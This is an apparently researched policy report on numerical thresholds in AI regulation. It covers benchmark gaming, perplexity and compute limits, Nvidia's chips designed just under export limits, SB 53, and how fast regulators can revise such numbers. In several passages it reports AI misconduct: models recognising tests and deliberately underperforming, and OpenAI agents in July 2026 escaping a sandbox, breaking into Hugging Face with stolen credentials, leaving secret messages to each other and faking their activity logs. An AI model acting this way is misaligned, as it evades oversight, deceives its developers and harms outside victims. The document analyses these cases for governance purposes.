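A law could impose duties on models that score high on a benchmark for a dangerous skill, such as breaking into computers, or it could permit the release of models that score well on a safety benchmark. Developers would want a low score under the first rule, as Formula 1's engine makers do when the FIA offers upgrades to weak engines, and a high score under the second. Most of the evidence on benchmark gaming concerns efforts to raise scores, because companies have mainly used benchmarks to advertise.

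The clearest case is Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and it took second place. That version was tuned for conversation. When the leaderboard tested the version that people could download, it ranked around 32nd. Meta had labelled its entry experimental, but the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have been clearer, and they changed their policies.

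*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues published later that month, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the Llama 4 release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck as well as quality. If 27 equally good variants had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the paper, and some of its authors worked at Cohere, whose models competed there, but the statistical point doesn't depend on the paper.

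A score can also be too high because the model has seen the questions. This can happen without any intention to cheat, since benchmarks circulate online and developers collect training text from the web. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand school arithmetic problems to match those in a popular benchmark. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. A regulator could keep its questions secret, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers may see them the first time the regulator uses them.

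A benchmark eventually stops being useful as models improve, even if no one games it. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can honestly score much above 93%. A threshold of 90% would have covered no model in 2020 and could not have distinguished between the best models by 2025.

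Benchmark scores also depend on the test setup. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. A law that imposed duties on models scoring at least 80% would cover GPT-6.2 Astra if it specified the adapted setup, but not if it specified the standard one. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but a law about dangerous capability should probably use the higher score, since a skilled user could also adapt the setup.

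### Products that recognise a test

Racing cars have passed static tests and then bent or sunk at speed without having to detect the test. But in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that nearly 500,000 of Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised a laboratory emissions test from signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

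Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems, but later pleaded guilty and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. The case is like Toyota's hidden restrictor rather than the double diffuser, because the cars broke the rule and the company hid how they did it.

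AI models can also recognise tests. A 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Other researchers have shown that models can deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring as usual on other tests. A model that did so could avoid a duty triggered by a high score, and one that behaved well only during tests could get a permission it didn't deserve.

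Unlike Volkswagen's software, a model might learn to do this without anyone at the company intending it, in which case there would be no fraud to prove. But American emissions law defines a "defeat device" by its effect rather than intent. The term covers a device that weakens the emission controls in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as protecting the engine.

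### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. An evaluator gives the model the start of a passage, notes the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, and repeats this for every token. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss.

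Suppose a model gave three successive correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and they average 0.77. Perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.15, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm for a model that has finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning. The formula for Models A and B predicts this kind of error.

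In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using perplexity to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Lower perplexity means a stronger model, so a limit would be a minimum perplexity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI companies on 30 November to agree on limits to AI's intelligence and to require safeguards before each increase.

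On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months.

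Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in algorithms. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute worked well for regulators when more pretraining reliably produced more capable models. That link has weakened so much that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in one training run. Such a developer's model would still have a low pretraining loss, and so low perplexity. Evaluators can also measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it has not yet saturated as MMLU scores did.

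### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan praised the proposal and published Anthropic's own losses, but argued that a limit on loss would have three drawbacks. The table gives some of these losses, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
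| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies' losses are not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. The index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, is Anthropic's version of one that the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so small differences between the companies' scores mean little.

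#### Loss misses reinforcement learning

Kaplan's first objection is that pretraining loss ignores gains from reinforcement learning. The figures support this, since a minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart.

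The ranking works better among models with similar later training. Anthropic's loss and index mostly moved together in 2026, although Opus 5.5 had a worse loss than the August internal model and scored slightly higher on the index. GPT-4.5 and o3 are an extreme pair because only o3 had extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of the problem from 19 downloadable reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity, Epoch's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall, so a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the rate of progress. Using ordinary web text instead of code barely changed the result, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's curve might reflect a growing share of code in its training data. But some of these models may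 have learned from the outputs of stronger private ones, an advantage the leading companies lack. Companies under a cap would also put more effort into reinforcement learning than the companies in Ivanov's data did.

#### Loss is easy to make worse

Kaplan also objects that a developer could raise its model's pretraining loss while giving up almost nothing. Customers don't pay for a low loss, and changes to the training objective or to how training ends can raise it without weakening the finished product. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might struggle to tell whether a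 developer had chosen an unusual training method to raise the loss.

This is a serious weakness. Comparing scores between companies is a smaller problem. Models divide text into tokens differently, which affects their scores, but Ivanov corrected for this. Larsen and colleagues also think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set.

Kaplan seems too optimistic in arguing that an index of finished models is harder to manipulate because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores show that a company could lower a result by nearly 30 points by using a less suitable setup, without changing the product. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index also relies on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so outsiders can't reproduce it.

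#### A limit could push companies toward riskier training

The last objection is that companies would respond by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the company's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment mistakenly rewards the wrong behaviour, more training in it strengthens that behaviour.

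Anthropic also compared four models in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Scores fell as the pretrained models became stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most aware that it was being evaluated and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison suggests that stronger pretraining helps, but it does not test what happens when a company adds more reinforcement learning to a weak model.

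There is also a risk that models with lower loss will be harder to monitor, because OpenAI found that they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve too.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions Anthropic's related concern that companies could use the time under a limit to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues explain that these methods would accumulate unused, so a company could make a sudden jump if it broke the limit or if developers relaxed it. They still favour the proposal because a delay is useful in itself and developers could improve an imperfect standard later.

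Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and track the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed reporting how much of that research AI does, how AI agents are overseen and how compute is allocated. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the government measure capability with a combined index that includes private benchmarks. Someone outside the company needs to check all of these measures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, where they could test unreleased models themselves.

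## What have numerical AI rules caught and missed so far?

Numerical AI rules have caught the most powerful chips and probably the largest models, but have missed others that fall below the limits and do much the same job. American export controls are the clearest case, because Nvidia openly designed chips to fall below their limits. Thresholds on training compute missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, although there is no public evidence that any developer kept a model small to escape a law. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July 2026, California's SB 53 apparently did not require a report, probably mainly because of how the law defines an incident rather than because of its compute threshold.

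### Nvidia's chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed an export licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had an arithmetic score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, met both conditions. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gave it a score of 4,992.

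The department included link speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia only needed to get below one of them. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in March 2023. Nvidia said that the A800 met the government's test and that buyers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit.

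| Chip | Arithmetic score | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Above the 2022 limits? | Above the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |

Slower links between chips hamper training, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. Its programmers arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. The H800 had been legal to export for most of 2023.

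The department closed the gap on 17 October 2023 by dropping the link condition, so any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence. The revised rule called this score total processing performance. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers could not avoid the threshold by combining many small, advanced chips.

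In practice the density limits put the ceiling well below 4,800. A data-centre chip scoring 2,400 or more escaped all the controls only if its density was under 1.6, which would require a silicon area of at least 1,500 square millimetres. Manufacturers can't make a single piece of silicon much larger than about 850 square millimetres. A chip scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 needed a density under 3.2.

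Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia built it on the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100 but switched off much of the arithmetic circuitry, which gave it a density of 2.9. The same score on a 700-square-millimetre piece would have given a density of 3.4, over the density limit. Nvidia therefore benefited under the rule from using a large piece of silicon and leaving part of it idle.

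The H20 could do only 15% as much arithmetic per second as the H100, so it was much worse for training, but its memory was faster. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token of an answer, and when it serves a single user, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, the H100 can read them about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times. AMD's Fangio processor exploited the same bottleneck in Formula 1's aerodynamic simulations.

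In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia could sell the H20 without a licence until April 2025, when the government told the company it would need one. The government cited the chip's memory and link speeds, which the 2023 rule did not limit. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell.

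The US government then loosened its controls. In August 2025 it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. A rule issued in January 2026 kept the 2023 limits on which chips need a licence. But it let officials consider applications for China case by case, instead of refusing them by default, if a chip scored below 21,000 and its memory ran at less than 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is well below both thresholds. The rules now included a separate threshold for memory speed, three years after the first rule.

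These chips were lawful, and Nvidia told the government and its customers what they were. The A800 is a clearer example of a loophole than the H20, because it kept all of the A100's arithmetic speed and defeated much of the rule's purpose. If the purpose was to slow the training of large models in China, the H20, with 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, was close to what the government wanted. In that case, the rule failed mainly because it ignored how much computing developers would soon be doing after training.

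### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models

No comparable product record exists for AI models, since developers usually keep their training compute totals secret. Sam McCandlish made an exception in a post on X on 4 December 2026, acknowledging that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage. According to IT之家, he wrote that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed, and that some of the models below 10²⁶ operations were well below it.

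McCandlish did not give a total for any model, list the models that fell below the threshold, or say whether his count included generating synthetic data. Including it, as the European Union's method does, could put a model just under 10²⁶ over the threshold, but this matters less for models far below it. He expected a threshold of 10²⁵ to cover more Claude models, which implies that at least some of them fall between the two figures.

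Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, pointed out in a comment on backslashN's post that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were above 10²⁶, that Opus 5.5 probably was too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below it. Nesov had earlier estimated from chip numbers and prices that the first Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶, but he now thinks they may have used a quarter of that. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or four, a regulator can't reliably tell from public information which side of the line a model is on.

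An earlier hint came in early 2025, when Anthropic contacted the academic Ethan Mollick about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Mollick, quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, the company said that it was not a 10²⁶ model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that future models would be much bigger. Later models may well have been bigger, but most of the 2026 models were still under the threshold.

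California's legislators knew that SB 53 would leave some models out. When they narrowed the bill in 2025 to meet opponents' concerns, one of the changes was to exclude models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis. In the bill's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), they wrote that models from smaller companies or "behind the frontier" might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. They evidently expected models below the threshold to be weaker. McCandlish's statement contradicts that, since some of the Claude models below the threshold had advanced the frontier and came from one of the largest developers.

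SB 53 covered Anthropic but missed some of its models. If Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it must publish a safety framework, but it need not publish a transparency report before releasing a model below that threshold, though it may publish the same information voluntarily. A more efficient company that never trained a model above the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its products were.

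### How many models are above each threshold?

No exact count exists of the models above either threshold. The best public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, which infers a model's training compute from its size and data, its hardware, or its performance. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold. Few were above 10²⁶, and the first that Epoch placed there was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025.

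President Biden's executive order had ended a month earlier, so by these estimates no developer released a model above its main threshold in the 15 months it was in force. The order may still have had an effect, because companies also had to report plans to train such models.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast extrapolates from past trends in compute. If other developers have become as efficient as Anthropic, the real numbers may be lower, but that would not mean there were fewer dangerous models.

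As of February 2026, only a few companies and models might meet the revenue and compute thresholds in California and New York, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). Political argument about the thresholds has also relied on rough figures. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a 10²⁵ threshold was about 100 times below the level of leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, McCandlish's post showed that 10²⁷ was at least ten times too high for most of that year's Claude models, although it could be about right for the largest models.

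Official figures should eventually be better for the lower threshold, because the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. But the list can't be read as an exact count of models above 10²⁵, since the Commission can add models and grant exceptions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Its only outside connection was an internal service that fetched software packages. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that the model-sharing site Hugging Face might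 hold the answers to their test, and broke in with the help of stolen credentials.

Hugging Face detected the attack, which involved more than 17,000 automated actions, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow could in principle have meant that the incident wasn't serious enough, or that the models were trained with too little compute to be frontier models. An incident counts only if it involves a frontier model, even if the company has other models that qualify.

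The evidence for the narrow definition is much stronger. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through the four kinds of incident in the law. Three require actual harm, at least bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a frontier model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

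Arnold and Llerena thought the break-in might meet some of these conditions but probably not all. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. The test was designed to elicit hacking on a set task, not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably did not apply. KQED therefore goes too far in writing that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The hardest condition to meet was catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

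The case that this was deception has grown stronger since then. In late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported on their investigation. According to Mission Local, they found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. One could argue that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack and falsifying records shows a higher risk of catastrophe, but the law has no test for how much higher the risk must be.

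The office's later explanation also points to the definition. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". OpenAI's proposals point to the definition as well. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company asked California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Neither change would lower the compute threshold.

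The other explanation comes mainly from McCandlish, who said, according to IT之家, that relying only on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. But he also said that Anthropic has no access to other developers' training data, so it is unclear how he would know the compute totals for OpenAI's models. None of the accounts of the incident gives them. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was no secret that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the severity of incidents, but she could equally have meant compute.

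State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That bill had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so if he is right, the models must have been above the threshold, and SB 53 missed the incident for some other reason. But Wiener was defending his own bill and may have known no more about the models' compute than anyone else.

The compute threshold could also have kept the incident from being reportable. Even a much broader definition would not have helped if both models were below the threshold, though lowering it to 10²⁵ would have changed nothing if they were already above it. A legislator who wants similar incidents reported would therefore do better to start with the definition. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also starts there, with recommendations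 that would expand incident reporting.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar break-outs shortly after OpenAI did, and Reuters later connected OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The compute threshold may matter more for Anthropic's incidents, because most of the company's recent models are below it.

It is harder to say what SB 53 has caught. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, California's public records law does not cover reports of critical safety incidents or the assessments developers submit of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state may therefore have received useful reports that outsiders can't see, but the public learned of the incidents it knows about from the companies,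 a victim and journalists.

### Has a developer kept a model small to avoid a law?

There is no public evidence that a developer has chosen a model's size to avoid a legal duty. Nvidia's chips show what such evidence could look like. The company announced a new chip soon after the rule, its specifications were public, and the changed figure was just below the limit.

Anthropic's models don't fit that pattern. Any company has commercial reasons to use less compute, whatever the law requires. Avoiding SB 53 for one model would save Anthropic fairly little, because its largest models seem to make it a frontier developer anyway. The law's duties and penalties are light, and a weaker model could cost far more in lost sales than complying would.

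Anthropic's support for a lower threshold supports the same conclusion, with one qualification. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient. Sacks objects that a 10²⁵ threshold would burden smaller companies and give well-funded laboratories an advantage. If so, Anthropic might gain from it, but that depends on who has to comply. According to IT之家, Anthropic's recommendation is for large developers, and a revenue test like California's would exempt most of the small companies Sacks has in mind.

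Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides only limited evidence, because Anthropic would have planned it while Biden's order was still in effect. By the time Anthropic released the model in February 2025, Trump had revoked the order, and SB 53 did not become law until seven months later, so no American law in force used the 10²⁶ threshold. The model's cost, a few tens of millions of dollars, probably explains its size better than either the order or SB 53 does.

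The incentive would be stronger under a law that required a licence or let a regulator block a release, as the federal proposals of late 2026 would. Avoiding such a law could save a company months, and the avoidance could be hard to detect. If developers published each model's training compute, researchers could look for bunching, an unusual number of models just below a threshold with few just above it. Economists use the same method to find companies that stay small to avoid a tax or regulation. SB 53's transparency reports don't have to include this figure, so nobody outside the companies can run the test.

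## How quickly can AI regulators change a number?

An AI regulator with the power to change a threshold could do so in about three to seven months once it had a draft. The European Commission has this power over the EU's 10²⁵ threshold but does not appear to have used it. Only the Legislature can change the 10²⁶ threshold in California's SB 53, because before passing the bill, lawmakers removed a state official's power to revise its scope.

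| Route | Can it change the threshold? | Steps with a set length | Fastest realistic time after drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Yes | Usually 4 weeks of public feedback, then 3 months for objections, which can become 6 | About 4 months, or 7 with the extension |
| European Commission guidelines | No, only how to count towards it | None in the AI Act | Just under 3 months in 2025 |
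| US agency rule | Only if Congress gives an agency the power | Usually 30 to 60 days of comments, then 30 or 60 days before the rule takes effect | 2 to 4 months, plus White House review |
| California regulation | Not under SB 53 | 45 days of comments, then up to 30 working days of legal review | About 3 months |
| Ordinary California law | Yes | 30 days before the first hearing; takes effect the following January | Nearly 12 months for SB 53 |
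| Urgent California law | Yes | 30 days before the first hearing; takes effect on signature | About 5 weeks, with two-thirds of both houses |

Racing's governing bodies dealt with most of their famous cases within a year, so these times are not long by comparison. But they count only the time after somebody has decided to act.

### Brussels and Washington

A delegated act lets the European Commission change limited parts of an EU law without a new legislative process. The AI Act requires the Commission to use one to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when changes in technology, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make it necessary. The Commission must first consult experts from the member states. Once it adopts the act, the European Parliament can block it by a majority of its members, and the Council, which represents national governments, by a qualified majority, but neither can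 set a different number. The change can take effect sooner if both say early that they won't object.

In December 2026 the presumption of systemic risk still began at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the figure in the Act as adopted in 2024. The Commission has less reason than California to change the number quickly, because it can individually designate a capable model that falls below the threshold.

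The Commission can issue guidelines faster than it can change the threshold, because Parliament and the Council have no chance to object to guidelines. It opened a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose models on 22 April 2025 and published them on 18 July. The guidelines kept the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP but said that developers must count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, so developers that generate such data will reach the threshold sooner.

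No US federal agency currently has a compute threshold for AI models that it could revise. President Biden's executive order required the commerce secretary to update its technical conditions regularly. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and allowed a month for comments. President Trump revoked the order four months later, before the department had issued a final rule.

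American rules also usually take much longer than the minimum time. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. Export controls are largely exempt from the comment procedure, yet the Commerce Department still took a year to close the gap that had let Nvidia export its A800 chip.

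### The power that California removed

California's lawmakers have considered three ways to keep the compute threshold current, each weaker than the one before. SB 1047, as it went through the Legislature in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new board. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

The next version gave the job to the Attorney General, who could have updated the definition of a "large developer" through rulemaking to keep up with the technology, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis of SB 53. In April 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments from the Institute for Law and AI, warned that numerical thresholds were particularly likely to become obsolete.

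The Attorney General's power was removed from the bill before the final vote. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September, lists the removal among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The bill instead requires the Department of Technology to send the Legislature recommendations once a year.

There was a reasonable case for the change. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, and would have decided both whom the law covered and whom to sue. Developers planning a long training run also want to know that the threshold won't change partway through. But a regulation would have gone through public comment and legal review, and lawmakers could have required a notice period instead of leaving only the Legislature able to correct the number.

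*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this arrangement is tolerable in California but would be much worse in federal law. California passes hundreds of substantive bills a year and could probably update the law when needed. Amending a federal statute can take years, even when most people agree on the change.

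### What the yearly review has to consider

The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, California's register of agency reports showed none filed (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department to say whether and how to update three definitions, so that "frontier model" covers models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" covers companies at that frontier, and "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced frontier developers. The department must consult widely and consider the thresholds in federal law and international standards. It should also prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training starts and outsiders can verify.

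These criteria conflict because developers can estimate training compute in advance, but outsiders can check a finished model more easily. The instruction to consider international standards somewhat supports 10²⁵, because the EU already uses it.

The department also stopped accepting public input for the review after 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models fell below the threshold. It can still consider later evidence, but the public had no second chance to submit any. Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below 10²⁶, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

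If the department recommends a lower threshold on 1 January 2027 and the Legislature agrees, an ordinary bill passed that September would take effect on 1 January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. An urgent bill could take effect in early 2027, but it would need a two-thirds vote in each house.

### California's proposals of late 2026

Newsom started a separate and faster review after the summer's break-outs. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on at least four possible changes:

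- placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories
- having outsiders verify companies' safety documents
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover loss of control

The compute threshold was not on the list.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. The recommendations that the Governor of California announced with it would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations include neither a new compute threshold nor a replacement for the old one.

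If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the baseline standards would apply below 10²⁶ and the number would matter less. But a statute would still have to define an AI company, and lawmakers may well use compute or revenue again to spare small firms. According to Hashim and colleagues, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would work with the Legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. They think the states are more likely than Congress to act quickly.

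Lawmakers introduced the first bills on 7 December, the opening day of the new session. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that the package includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and plans for emergency shutdowns. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes one of the bills, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, from Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta.

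Becker's bill would limit the share of computing power a company could use for recursive self-improvement, and would make companies wait before using a new model internally to train other models. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both limits every quarter. Companies would publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between safety work and new capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the reports.

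A limit on a share is a different kind of number from 10²⁶. It doesn't become looser just because the company buys more chips, although better algorithms would still let the company do more within the same share. Companies would also have to decide which work counts as self-improvement, much as Formula 1 teams have to decide which spending counts toward the cost cap. Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, without naming them. A ranking like this stays current without amendment, but someone would have to measure how fast each laboratory is moving.

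Quarterly changes would be hard to fit into California's normal procedure for regulations. The 45 days of comments and 30 working days of legal review add up to about 87 days, and a quarter lasts about 91, so the office would have about four days to study the evidence and write the new limit. For quarterly changes to work, the bill would need to exempt them from the usual steps or set out a formula in advance.

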